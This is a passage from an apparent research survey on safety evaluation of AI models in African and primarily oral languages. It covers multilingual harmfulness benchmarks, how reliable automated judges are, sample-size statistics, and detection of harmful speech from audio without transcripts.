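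Average scores can hide the results for such languages even when a test includes them. In an example from Yong and colleagues' survey, the open model Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. A developer choosing by the average would pick ChatGPT (85.6) over Google's PaLM-2 (82.2), even though ChatGPT's lowest score in any language was 62.6 and PaLM-2's was 70.1.

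### Translated requests and local ones

*TukaBench* contains both kinds of request, in three sets. For the first set, translators translated 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a widely used English test, into seven African languages and kept their Western settings. For the second set, two native speakers adapted the English requests to African settings before translation, so that a question about cheating in online exams became one about Uganda's national school exams. The third set has 343 new requests about local harms, such as forging exam results in Sokoto, Nigeria, or founding an online church to defraud people with prophecies.

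Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 judged harmful for the translated, adapted and new requests, in that order.

| Model | English | Average of seven African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 / 23 / 24 | 15 / 28 / 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 / 7 / 9 | 3 / 11 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 / 17 / 23 | 32 / 38 / 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 / 11 / 20 | 4 / 8 / 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 / 21 / 23 | 18 / 23 / 22 |
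| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 / 12 / 22 | 19 / 20 / 20 |

The paper concludes that local content makes models more vulnerable. The effect is clearest in English, where all six models gave more harmful answers to the adapted requests and still more to the new ones. In the African languages, it is strong for the two GPT models but almost absent for DeepSeek. DeepSeek looks perfectly safe in English and much worse in African languages when tested with the translated requests, but it is about equally unsafe in both with the new ones. A translated test can therefore exaggerate the gap between languages and miss a weakness that also exists in English. One likely reason is that models have learned to recognise JailbreakBench's familiar requests in English.

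The three sets also differ in difficulty. The researchers deliberately made the new requests harder by removing those that GPT-5.2 refused easily. The adapted requests were not filtered this way, so filtering cannot explain the rise for them, but they contained more names and details than the originals and were not exact equivalents.

Across all three sets and 16 models, refusals fell from 78.1 per cent in English to 62.7 per cent in six African languages. Most of the lost refusals became deflections, or answers that missed the point, which rose from 6.1 to 20.1 per cent. Harmful answers rose only from 15.8 to 17.2 per cent.

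Data collectors in Nigeria wrote even the new requests in English, though the subjects are local. Software then translated the requests, and native speakers corrected the results and changed names, places and institutions to suit each language. A threat that Igbo speakers usually make through a proverb would be unlikely to appear among these requests, because nobody started from an Igbo sentence.

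*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions by African experts and left most of the remaining work to AI. In an earlier Google project, 155 doctors, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and other experts in six countries had written 8,091 sensitive questions in seven languages. *UbuntuGuard* uses some of the English ones, including a question about young Nigerian smokers who believe their age protects them from harm. GPT-5, rather than an African institution or community, wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should handle each question in the country concerned. Two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated them into African languages.

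*UbuntuGuard* tests whether models can tell if a conversation breaks a set of rules. It scores them with F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 97.3 when everything was in English, 84.9 when only the conversation was in an African language, and 78.3 when both the conversation and the rules were. PolyGuard scored between 58 and 61 in all three conditions. *UbuntuGuard* does not include a translated Western test for comparison, so its results show the effect of language but not of local content.

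Its quality filter also removed much of the material in some languages. A model scored each translation, and the researchers discarded every pair of rules and conversation in which either part scored below 70 per cent. That left 98 of 388 test pairs in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja. Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, scored almost zero and dropped out entirely. To set the threshold, four native speakers, of Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, had each checked 20 pairs. These checks did not include Tumbuka, so it is unclear whether its translations were bad or the scoring model could not assess the language accurately. Either way, a test that depends on machine translation tends to lose the languages that software handles worst.

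Translation can miss whole categories of harm. Mustafa and Wu cite IndoSafety, an Indonesian test with seven local categories, including regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. None of these appears in two widely used Western lists of harms. CultureGuard, another dataset in their review, replaces American social security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but keeps the Western idea of what counts as harm.

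A harmful request can also stop being harmful when it is used to test a model in another country. Canadian testers found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was pointless for Cantonese speakers in Canada, because the copyright had expired there.

### A test that needs no standard spelling

That Cantonese test is one of the closest things to a safety test of a primarily oral language. It was part of an exercise by safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union, which also produced the 31-point difference between two models in Kiswahili. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes Cantonese as primarily spoken, with over 85 million native speakers and no standard written form. The exercise used only text and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Both are now old,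 given that *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) first appeared in February 2025.

The Canadian team translated 148 requests into the written Cantonese of Hong Kong. Translation software kept producing Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct the results heavily. The two models rarely answered in Cantonese. One replied entirely in English to half the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to 42 per cent. The other replied in Mandarin to 43 per cent and in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin to 42 per cent. The answers were reasonably safe, but they are weak evidence that an assistant speaking Cantonese would be safe.

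A test could instead use only speech. The following procedure combines methods from safety research and language documentation, which records languages that may disappear. It assumes that the organisers have already agreed consent and pay with the speakers.

1. Collect the scenarios in speech. Speakers discuss the frauds, quarrels, remedies and poisons they know, and what someone might ask an assistant about them. Organisers suggest an aim, such as getting money out of an elderly relative, but never a sentence to translate. Each harmful request also needs a clearly harmless partner with similar vocabulary. Researchers have done this in writing: 110 Arabic speakers supplied 12,000 prompts for a test called AraSafe, although about two-thirds of them came from Egypt. Collecting safety scenarios entirely by voice is still a proposal.

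2. Record several people making each request in their own words, in different dialects. In IndoSafety, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave many more unsafe answers in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese. RedVox used real voices, but the volunteers read prepared text. Nobody appears to have tested freely worded requests across the dialects of an unwritten language. To keep track of the recordings, organisers could borrow from oral historians in New Zealand, who, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026), tend to rely on time-coded summaries more than transcripts.

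3. Have a second speaker repeat and translate each recording aloud. This person does not know the scenario. Repeating a recording slowly and clearly, which linguists call respeaking, provides a clean copy. A spoken translation into a shared language, probably Swahili in the case of Hadza, then lets outsiders check that the request is still harmful. If a third speaker's translation differs on the dangerous part, the organisers record the request again. Linguists have tried oral translation: *Leveraging translations for speech transcription in low-resource settings* (2018) describes collections of endangered-language speech with spoken translations, which software can transcribe if the shared language is well resourced. Using it to check harmful requests is a proposal.

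4. Test comprehension separately, since a low rate of harmful answers may only mean that the model understood little. The tester plays each recording and asks the model, in the shared language, what the speaker wants. The harmless partners provide a second check, because a model may refuse to describe a dangerous request. They must be plainly innocent: GPT-5.2 refused 72 per cent of *TukaBench*'s harmless requests in English. Researchers have tried comprehension tests in written languages, including with simple spoken questions, but apparently not in unwritten ones.

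5. Let speakers judge the spoken answers. Three people listen to each answer without knowing which model produced it or how the others voted. They sort it as a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection, with separate labels for the wrong language and for speech that nobody can understand. *TukaBench* used three native speakers per language for typed answers. For spoken answers in an unwritten language, this too is a proposal. Some answers also need an expert, such as a nurse who can listen to an oral translation and decide whether a dose is dangerous.

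The respoken copies also help diagnose a model's errors. If it interprets the slow version correctly but not the original, the problem is probably noise or fast speech rather than the language itself.

Some teams can use a related written language as a bridge. The Hokkien researchers found that written Mandarin helped them create translation data and train their system. This would not work for Hadza, which has no known close relative.

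The procedure saves work mainly on the answers. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* cites a survey of 51 linguists in which an hour of recording took up to 40 hours to transcribe word by word. At that rate, 200 requests of 15 seconds each would take about 33 hours to transcribe, which a small project could manage. One-minute answers to all 200 would take another 133 hours for every model tested.

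Before using the method on an unwritten language, researchers could try it on Khasi or Wolof, scoring the same recordings once by ear and once from careful transcripts. If the two sets of scores differed widely, the method would need fixing before anyone relied on it for Hadza.

### Can a language model judge the answers?

Asking speakers to judge every answer is slow, and most large studies use a language model instead. In the joint exercise, the automated judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9 per cent of labels in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. They disagreed on no more than 5 per cent in four languages, including Kiswahili and Cantonese. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, cites these disagreements when discussing tests for the most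 dangerous capabilities.

Low disagreement does not prove that the judge works in a language. The Cantonese test left out jailbreaks, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them. Its annotator also found that the judge accepted answers that encouraged a harmful idea, as long as they gave no detailed steps.

The Japanese results show that a judge can have high agreement with humans and still make serious errors. Human annotators found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable. The judge flagged 41 of these and no others, so it agreed with the annotators on 90 per cent of answers but missed almost half of the unacceptable ones. For the other model, it flagged only 11 of 30 unacceptable answers.

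Kappa is meant to correct for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first Japanese case, chance agreement was about 74 per cent, because both the judge and the humans considered most answers acceptable:

κ = (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.62

Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial", but here the judge marked about 10 per cent of answers unsafe, while humans marked 20 per cent. Reports should therefore also state what share of unsafe answers the judge caught.

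Some newer studies found higher agreement. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi for the choice between safe and unsafe. In *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o and 18 bilingual annotators reached an average of 0.64 on 3,000 answers with four possible labels. All these languages have established scripts and tens of millions of speakers, so the results are weak evidence about a language that barely appears in the judge's training data.

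*TukaBench* found weaker agreement between judges and human annotators in several African languages. The table gives the percentage of typed answers that each judge labeled the same way as most of the annotators.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
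| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

These figures are not corrected for chance, so they cannot be compared with the kappas. No single judge was best in every language. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 5 improved agreement by nine points in Igbo but reduced it by eight in Kiswahili.

GPT-4.1 may also have made the models look safer than they were. Across these six languages, it labelled about 18 per cent of five models' answers harmful. Human annotators, who labelled answers to only 50 of the prompts, found 33 per cent harmful. Part of the difference may come from the smaller set of prompts, but the paper describes the human-labelled sample as representative.

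Many of the judges' mistakes involve politeness and wording. In Kiswahili, the judge in the joint exercise did not count an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. In Farsi, where an outright refusal can sound impolite, models often gave an explanation first, and the judge missed refusals in the middle of an answer. The judge also flagged a story about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition in Farsi, where the hero had an Afghan name, but not in English, where he was called Caleb. Developers of a judge for an unwritten language would have few examples of how its speakers decline politely.

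Human judgements can also be unreliable. The Japanese annotators could see the automated labels, which may have increased agreement. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and one sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. In *TukaBench*, the three annotators each chose a different label for 36 of 250 Amharic answers. But annotators can agree more in a smaller language than in English. Mustafa and Wu cite a set of hate-speech tests in which agreement (kappa) was 0.63 in Bodo, a language of north-east India, and 0.37 in English.

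*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) advises researchers to check a judge in every language, have people evaluate at least a small subset, and state which people they compared it with. The Japanese figures are a reason to check it for every model as well. If a judge raises no false alarms, researchers can estimate the true unsafe rate by dividing the share of answers it flags by the share of unsafe answers it catches. For the first model, that gives 10.25 / 0.506 ≈ 20 per cent, which matches the human figure. Using the second model's detection rate instead (11 out of 30, or 37 per cent) would give 28 per cent.

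An automated judge could assess Hadza answers from spoken Swahili translations. It might catch explicit instructions for making a poison, but it would be judging the translator's words. Hadza speakers would still have to label a sample of the original answers to find out how much the judge missed.

### How many requests are enough?

Human judging limits the size of a test. *TukaBench*'s annotators labelled answers to 50 prompts for each model and language, and a first test in an unwritten language might be no larger. Suppose that a model gives five unsafe answers to 50 requests. The measured rate is 10 per cent, but another 50 requests could easily produce two or nine. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

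(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.10), n is the number of requests (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from about 4 to 21 per cent. If the requests are a random sample of those that matter, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 per cent of the time.

| Unsafe answers | Measured rate | 95% interval |
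|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0–7% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 4–21% |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 11–33% |
| 40 of 400 | 10% | 7–13% |

A model that gives no harmful answers to 50 requests could still have a true harmful-answer rate of 7 per cent. A test of that size also could not reliably distinguish a model with a rate of 10 per cent from one with a rate of 20 per cent. Researchers would need about 200 requests per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Small samples also make published results uncertain. People judged two of Grok-4's 50 answers in Igbo harmful, a rate of 4 per cent with an uncertainty interval from about 1 to 13 per cent.

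Several recordings of one scenario add less information than the same number of different scenarios. If a model refuses to explain how to poison cattle when one person asks, it will probably refuse the next person too. A rough correction is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

In this formula, m is the number of recordings per scenario, and r measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose five people each record the same ten scenarios and r is 0.5. The 50 recordings carry about as much information as 50 / 3 ≈ 17 independent requests, and the interval around a rate of 10 per cent widens to roughly 3 to 32 per cent.

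Organisers still need several voices to find out whether a model fails with particular dialects or older speakers. But if they want a more precise overall rate and can pay for only 50 more recordings, they should use them for new scenarios. Having more people judge the same 50 answers would make the labels more reliable but would not enlarge the sample.

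## Can harmful speech be detected without a transcript?

People threaten and insult one another in voice notes, live audio rooms and radio programmes, and someone has to find those recordings before anyone can judge them. The usual method is to transcribe the speech and search the text for dangerous words, but this fails where transcripts are unreliable or impossible. Researchers have tried searching recordings for the sound of particular words, and training software to label a recording as abusive without transcribing it. Nobody appears to have published a test of either approach in an unwritten language, but some of the methods need no text in the language they search.

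### Searching for a word by its sound

Suppose that a team monitoring Kenyan radio wants to find the Swahili word *mende* ("cockroaches"), which can be an insult for a group of people. Jacobs, Rakotonirina and colleagues (2023), in *Towards hate speech detection in low-resource languages*, searched for such words with acoustic word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents something, in this case a short stretch of sound. Recordings of the same word should get similar vectors, whoever is speaking. The search has five steps:

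1. The team gathers about ten spoken examples of each keyword.
2. Software cuts the broadcasts into overlapping segments of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. It tries several lengths and many starting points, because it does not know where words begin and end.
3. A neural network turns every segment and every example into a vector of 100 numbers.
4. The software averages the ten example vectors for a keyword and measures the distance from this average to each segment.
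5. It flags an utterance if the closest segment in it is nearer than a chosen threshold.

The measure in step 4 is the cosine distance between the keyword's vector q and the segment's vector s:

distance = 1 − (q · s) / (|q| × |s|)

The software calculates q · s by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. |q| and |s| are the vectors' lengths. The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. With only two numbers per vector, (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 apart, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are 1 apart. With a threshold of 0.3, the software would accept the first pair as the same word and reject the second.

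The network learned from 300,000 pairs of recordings in Abkhazian, Czech, Basque, Swedish and Tamil. Each pair contained the same word spoken twice, and the network had to reconstruct one recording from the other. This trained it to keep the sounds of the word and ignore the speaker's voice. It had no labelled training data in Swahili or Wolof, the two test languages. To search a language, it needed only about a minute of keywords spoken in that language, and Hadza speakers could record that much in an afternoon.

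### The test in Wolof and Swahili

Jacobs and colleagues compared this method with speech recognisers they had trained on 30 hours, one hour or five minutes of transcribed speech. They first tested the systems on clean recordings of people reading aloud, with ordinary words as keywords. These recordings had transcripts, so the researchers could measure precision (the share of flagged utterances that contain the keyword) and recall (the share of utterances containing the keyword that the system flags). They then searched broadcasts from three Kenyan stations for 14 words that Swahili-speaking media analysts considered inflammatory. A native speaker listened to 100 flagged utterances from each system.

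The columns for read speech give precision, recall and F1, in that order. All figures are percentages.

| System | Swahili, read aloud | Wolof, read aloud | Swahili radio, precision | Flagged radio clips with music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser, 30 hours | 98 / 99 / 98 | 93 / 87 / 90 | 52 | 30 |
| Recogniser, one hour | 96 / 76 / 85 | 93 / 74 / 83 | 42 | 29 |
| Recogniser, five minutes | 95 / 43 / 59 | 88 / 46 / 60 | 36 | 17 |
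| Word embeddings | 57 / 56 / 57 | 44 / 58 / 50 | 45 | 2 |

On the clean recordings, even the five-minute recogniser had a slightly higher F1 than the embeddings in Swahili and a clearly higher one in Wolof. It got 62 per cent of Swahili words wrong, but the keywords it did transcribe were nearly always correct. The embeddings found more of the keywords but produced many more false alarms. Their F1 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the test recordings.

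On radio audio, the embeddings came second to the 30-hour recogniser. The paper describes the two as similar and concludes that embeddings cope better with unfamiliar audio. The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. With 100 clips per system, the uncertainty interval around 45 per cent runs from about 36 to 55, so chance could explain the gap between the embeddings and any of the recognisers. The selection of clips also favoured the embeddings, because the native speaker heard their 100 closest matches but a random 100 of the roughly 150 utterances that a typical recogniser flagged. The recognisers gave no confidence scores, so their clips could not be ranked.

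Music seems to explain much of the recognisers' decline. The researchers had tried to remove it beforehand, but some remained, and the recognisers often mistook it for keywords. If none of the 30 music clips flagged by the 30-hour recogniser had contained a keyword, its precision on the other 70 would have been 52/70, or 74 per cent. The true figure is lower because a few songs did contain one. Still, a better music filter might restore much of the recogniser's lead.

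No one knows any system's recall on the radio recordings, because nobody transcribed the 19,716 utterances or listened to all of them. The embeddings' 45 correct matches would be half of the total if the collection contained 90 utterances with a keyword, but only 5 per cent if it contained 900. Recall matters more than precision to someone trying to prevent violence. To estimate it, a team would have to listen to a large random sample of the unflagged clips as well as checking the flagged ones.

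A longer account in Jacobs's thesis, *Multilingual acoustic word embeddings for zero-resource languages* (2024), shows where the method loses accuracy. An embedding network trained on 30 hours of labelled Swahili, and given the true boundaries between words, reached an F1 of 93 on the clean recordings. Without the boundaries, the F1 fell to 78, and without Swahili training data to 57. Choosing the best threshold for each keyword would have raised the average F1 from 57 to 69, but a team starting work in a new language has no labelled recordings to choose it with. Short words are probably the hardest. The clean Swahili test used only keywords of five letters or more, whereas the radio list included *vita* ("war"), *damu* ("blood") and three other four-letter words.

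### A keyword is not yet hate speech

The native speaker in the radio test judged only whether each flagged clip contained the keyword, not whether the clip was hateful. Jacobs and colleagues give the English example "do not kill your neighbour", which contains "kill" but is the opposite of incitement. Their keyword list also includes *majimbo* ("states"), *kabila* ("tribe") and *kitendawili* ("riddle"), which can be loaded words in Kenyan politics but must also occur often in news bulletins and children's programmes. The 45 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of flagged clips that were hateful. If one in ten correct matches were hateful, only 4.5 per cent of flagged clips would be. The researchers intended human moderators to review whatever the software flagged.

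Keyword search also misses hatred expressed in ordinary words. A speaker can call for an attack through a proverb or a joke about the neighbours without using any of the 14 words. Speakers who know that someone is listening can also switch to a new code word. A team that learns of the new word can add it to a sound-based search with only a few recordings, without revising a spelling list or retraining a recogniser.

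### Better search, and radio monitoring in practice

In *Low-resource keyword spotting using contrastively trained transformer acoustic word embeddings*, Herreilers, Jacobs and Niesler (2025) improved the method and tested it on radio in Bambara and Luganda, a language of Uganda. Their network learns by moving its representations of the same word closer together and those of different words further apart, instead of by reconstructing one recording from another. They trained it on Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and Sesotho. On average, 75.8 per cent of the ten highest-ranked utterances for each keyword contained it in Luganda, and 82.2 per cent in Bambara.

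This study also estimates recall on real broadcasts. For a keyword that occurs in N utterances, the researchers measured the share of the top N results that contain it, which makes precision and recall equal. The average was 63.4 per cent in Luganda and 68.1 per cent in Bambara. On the development recordings, the new network scored 68.8 per cent in Luganda, compared with 48.5 per cent for the type of network used in 2023. But the figures cover only the 12 Luganda and 23 Bambara keywords that occurred in at least ten utterances, and the study did not test hate terms. The Bambara team also had over two hours of spoken examples from 139 people, far more than the minute of audio in the Kenyan test.

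None of the four training languages is related to Bambara, yet training on Swahili alone worked almost as well for Bambara as training on all four. A network trained on a few well-resourced languages might therefore work for an isolated language such as Hadza, although Hadza has click consonants that most of the usual training languages lack. isiXhosa has clicks, so it would be an obvious addition to the training set.

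*Lightweight Adaptation of Self-Supervised Features using Discovered Spoken-Term Pairs* (Abrahamson, Visser and Kamper, November 2026) describes a method that needs no transcribed speech in any language beyond whatever was used to train the underlying speech model. Software finds stretches of sound that recur in untranscribed recordings and are therefore probably the same word, and a small network learns from these pairs. With 1.2 hours of Xitsonga, a South African language, average precision in matching words rose from 64.9 per cent to between 82.9 and 85.2 per cent, depending on the network. Most of the gain came from matching words across speakers, which is what a search through radio or voice notes requires. However, the recordings were of people reading aloud, and the method has not yet been tested on audio with music, adverts or people talking over one another.

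Automatic transcription also needs less training data than it used to. *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025) reports word error rates below 50 per cent in Manx and Cornish after training on 40 minutes of short recordings. The Swahili results suggest that a recogniser this inaccurate can still find some keywords with few false alarms, at least in clean audio. For a primarily oral language with a usable alphabet, such as Wolof, an hour spent transcribing may help more than a better embedding network. For Hadza, sound-based search avoids having to agree on a spelling first.

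The organisations known to monitor radio this way mostly use transcripts. The American broadcaster KPBS (2016) reported on a United Nations experiment in Uganda that filtered radio broadcasts so that the views of rural people could influence where aid went. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data-analysis office, describes a later tool that used speech recognition to follow public radio in Mali almost in real time for the peacekeeping force there, but gives no accuracy figures. Glennie Webster, writing for the research company ORB, says that its commercial product monitors radio in 12 countries and can transcribe and translate more than 140 languages, but ORB publishes no error rates either. Herreilers and colleagues note that the UN has funded keyword search for years, and argue that in an emergency there is no time to build a speech recogniser. No public account appears to describe embedding-based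 search being used regularly to find hate speech.

### Classifying a recording directly

A classifier evaluates the whole utterance instead of looking for listed words. The broadest one for speech is Meta's *MuTox*. Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) had native speakers label 20,000 short clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages, including Swahili, Bengali, Urdu and Tagalog. Profanity, hate speech, pornographic language and bullying counted as toxic.

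The classifier uses an encoder called SONAR to turn a spoken or written sentence into a vector, and a small network to label that vector as toxic or harmless. SONAR gives sentences with similar meanings nearby vectors, whatever their language, so a network trained on English and Spanish can be applied to Bengali without any Bengali labels.

Costa-jussà and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random toxic clip a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Trained only on English and Spanish, the classifier averaged 0.77 on the other languages, and adding training data in those languages raised the average only to 0.79. Running the same classifier on transcripts gave 0.80, so skipping the transcript lowered the score only slightly on average. The gap was large in some languages, such as English, which scored 0.63 on audio and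 0.75 on transcripts. Swahili, the only African language of the 30 apart from Arabic, was among the weakest at 0.68.

The obvious alternative is to check a transcript against a word list, as Meta's ETOX does for 200 languages. ETOX flags innocent uses of listed words and misses abuse that contains none of them. On average it caught 35 per cent of toxic clips, and only 17 per cent of its flags were correct. MuTox caught 48 per cent from audio and 58 per cent from transcripts when set so that about 30 per cent of its flags were correct for most languages. The MuTox paper's headline claim of a doubled F1, from 0.19 to 0.38, is for the version that reads transcripts, so it doesn't measure detection from audio alone. In Urdu, however, the audio version caught 88 per cent of 278 toxic clips, while ETOX caught none.

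Results for individual languages can be very unstable. In Swahili, the audio version caught 2 per cent of toxic clips in one test set and 61 per cent in another. The sets contained only 45 and 89 toxic clips, and small shifts in the threshold can change such results completely.

MuTox also depends on an encoder that supports the language. As of March 2024, SONAR covered 200 languages in writing but only 57 in speech. For a language outside the 57, the vector does not reliably represent what the speaker said, so the classifier cannot classify the speech meaningfully. To add a language to the encoder, developers would need recordings matched with text or translations. Spoken translations into Swahili, like those proposed above for testing assistants in Hadza, might work.

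General-purpose audio models can also detect harmful speech without a transcript. *AHELM* (2025), a broad test of such models, used MuTox clips and found that GPT-4o mini Audio classified 87.4 per cent correctly, compared with an average of about 75 per cent across all the models. High accuracy is easier to reach when most clips are harmless. Software that labelled every clip in MuTox's full English collection harmless would be right 84 per cent of the time.

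### Tone of voice and veiled threats

A threat such as "it would be a shame if something happened to your family" contains no offensive word. MuTox's annotators could mark a clip as toxic because of its effect on the listener, choosing among an aggressive tone, an aggressively raised voice, and a veiled or open threat. In principle, a classifier trained on such labels could learn to detect toxic speech that a word list would miss.

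The data contain few examples from which to learn it. Only a small share of ordinary speech is toxic, so Costa-jussà and colleagues used text classifiers to choose clips that were likely to be toxic for the annotators. Those classifiers would rarely select a calm threat in polite words. The researchers acknowledge that the collection may lean towards toxicity in the text. SONAR may also discard some of the tone, because it is designed to represent meaning.

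Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, built a collection to fill this gap. It has 32,561 English clips, including 6,728 in which only the delivery is toxic. Their own classifier identified toxic delivery with an F1 of 83.3, compared with 19.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.3 for GPT-4o Audio, which almost never recognised it. Their classifier had an advantage because it had trained on the same collection and the general models had not. On a separate English collection, where the toxicity was in the words, its lead over GPT-4o Audio was smaller. It scored 72.3 per cent against 69.2 in balanced accuracy, which gives toxic and harmless clips equal weight.

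In this collection, toxic delivery also covers only sarcasm, horror and sexual suggestion. Software generated many of the clips in the voices of chosen characters, so they are probably more theatrical than real speech. This evidence does not show that a classifier could detect a quiet threat against a family, let alone in another language. Sarcasm sounds different across languages, and in a tonal language a change of pitch may only change which word is spoken.

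Anger may carry over better between languages. Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages*, used an encoder trained only on English descriptions of sounds to detect abusive clips in ten Indian languages, including Bhojpuri and Haryanvi, which people mostly speak rather than write. A simple classifier trained on labelled clips from all ten languages reached an average score of 76.6, on a scale where guessing gives about 50. In the five languages with a published comparison, it came within about three points of systems built specifically for the task. Leaving the target language out of training lowered scores only slightly on average, and raised them in Tamil.

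This is the most encouraging result for unwritten languages, because the system used no transcripts and its encoder had not been trained on any of the ten languages. A team would need only listeners who can say whether a clip is abusive. But the system does need labels from some source. When Sankaran and colleagues gave the encoder only a written description of hate speech to match, scores fell to between 53.6 and 65.6. The ten languages also belong to two families in one region, and the clips all come from a single collection, so the classifier may have learned how people there swear and shout. Elsewhere, it could flag heated football commentary and miss a politician calmly describing a minority as vermin.

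### Toxicity added by translation

Speech translation can create offensive speech that nobody uttered. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project to translate 200 languages, calls this added toxicity and traces it to wrongly chosen or hallucinated words. *Seamless* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Meta's speech translator turned the spoken English sentence "Hi I'm a dark-skinned sister" into Portuguese for "I am a dark and stupid sister". A Portuguese speaker who knows no English would blame the woman or think she was insulting herself. The listener has no way to check the translation, and if the original language is unwritten, there is no text to show someone else later.

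Such errors are rare in the languages tested. By the word-list measure, the translator added toxicity to between 0.10 and 0.37 per cent of sentences, averaged over the language pairs in which it added any. By the MuTox measure, the rate reached about 3.5 per cent on a set of sentences about people's identities. These languages all had enough data to train a translator. Hallucinations are more common where data are scarce, so the rate would probably be higher in a newly added language.

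To reduce added toxicity, a method called MinTox translates a sentence and checks the translation for toxic words. If it finds any, it checks the original, and if the original seems clean, it bans those words and translates again. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) reports that this removes between 25 and 95 per cent of added toxicity. When Barrault and colleagues used MinTox on the identity sentences, the rate in text translations fell from 0.10 to 0.02 per cent by the word-list measure, but only from 2.84 to 2.81 per cent by MuTox's. The word-list measure overstates the improvement because MinTox works by banning words on that list.

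MinTox could also do harm in a poorly supported language. If a speaker makes a threat and the detector misses it in the original, MinTox will treat the threat as a translation error and remove it. Translation systems already lose threats without MinTox. When Meta's staff tried to provoke errors in one version of the system, about 48 per cent of the toxicity errors were deletions and 25 per cent were additions. In a more expressive version the proportions were roughly reversed, though the staff had used different prompts. For a moderator who relies on translations, a deleted threat is worse than an added one, because nothing in the English version would prompt a second look.

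### Why most alarms are false

Detectors are usually tested on collections in which toxic speech is common. In real broadcasts and voice notes it is rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that a radio archive contains 100,000 utterances, 100 of them hateful. A detector catches 60 per cent of the hateful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

correct alarms = 100 × 0.60 = 60

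false alarms = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

precision = 60 / (60 + 999) ≈ 5.7 per cent

About 17 of every 18 alarms are false, although the detector correctly classifies 99 per cent of harmless utterances. It also misses 40 hateful utterances. The table shows results for the same detector on archives with different shares of hate speech. The share in the first row matches the share of toxic clips in MuTox's English data.

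| Hateful utterances in 100,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 9,600 | 840 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 990 | 38% |
| 100 | 60 | 999 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

The 92 per cent figure is accurate for the test, but a developer who reported it would mislead anyone planning to use the detector on radio broadcasts.

Whether 999 false alarms are too many depends on how the flagged clips are used. At ten seconds per utterance, the archive is about 278 hours long, or nearly twelve days of continuous broadcasting from one station. A speaker of the language could listen to all 1,059 flagged clips in about three hours, far less time than the whole archive would take. If a platform deleted flagged clips automatically, it would remove 999 harmless utterances along with 60 hateful ones.

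Even perfect recall would raise the precision only to 9 per cent. To make half of the alarms correct while still catching 60 per cent of hate speech, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.06 per cent. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of harmless recordings in the language, which few small languages have.

A cheaper option is to require two detectors, such as a keyword search and a classifier, to agree. If each had the rates above and their errors were independent, both would flag 36 of the 100 hateful utterances and about 10 harmless ones, for a precision of 78 per cent. But requiring agreement would increase the number of missed hateful utterances from 40 to 64. In practice the detectors' errors would probably overlap, so there would be more than 10 false alarms.

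## How do platforms moderate languages their systems barely cover?

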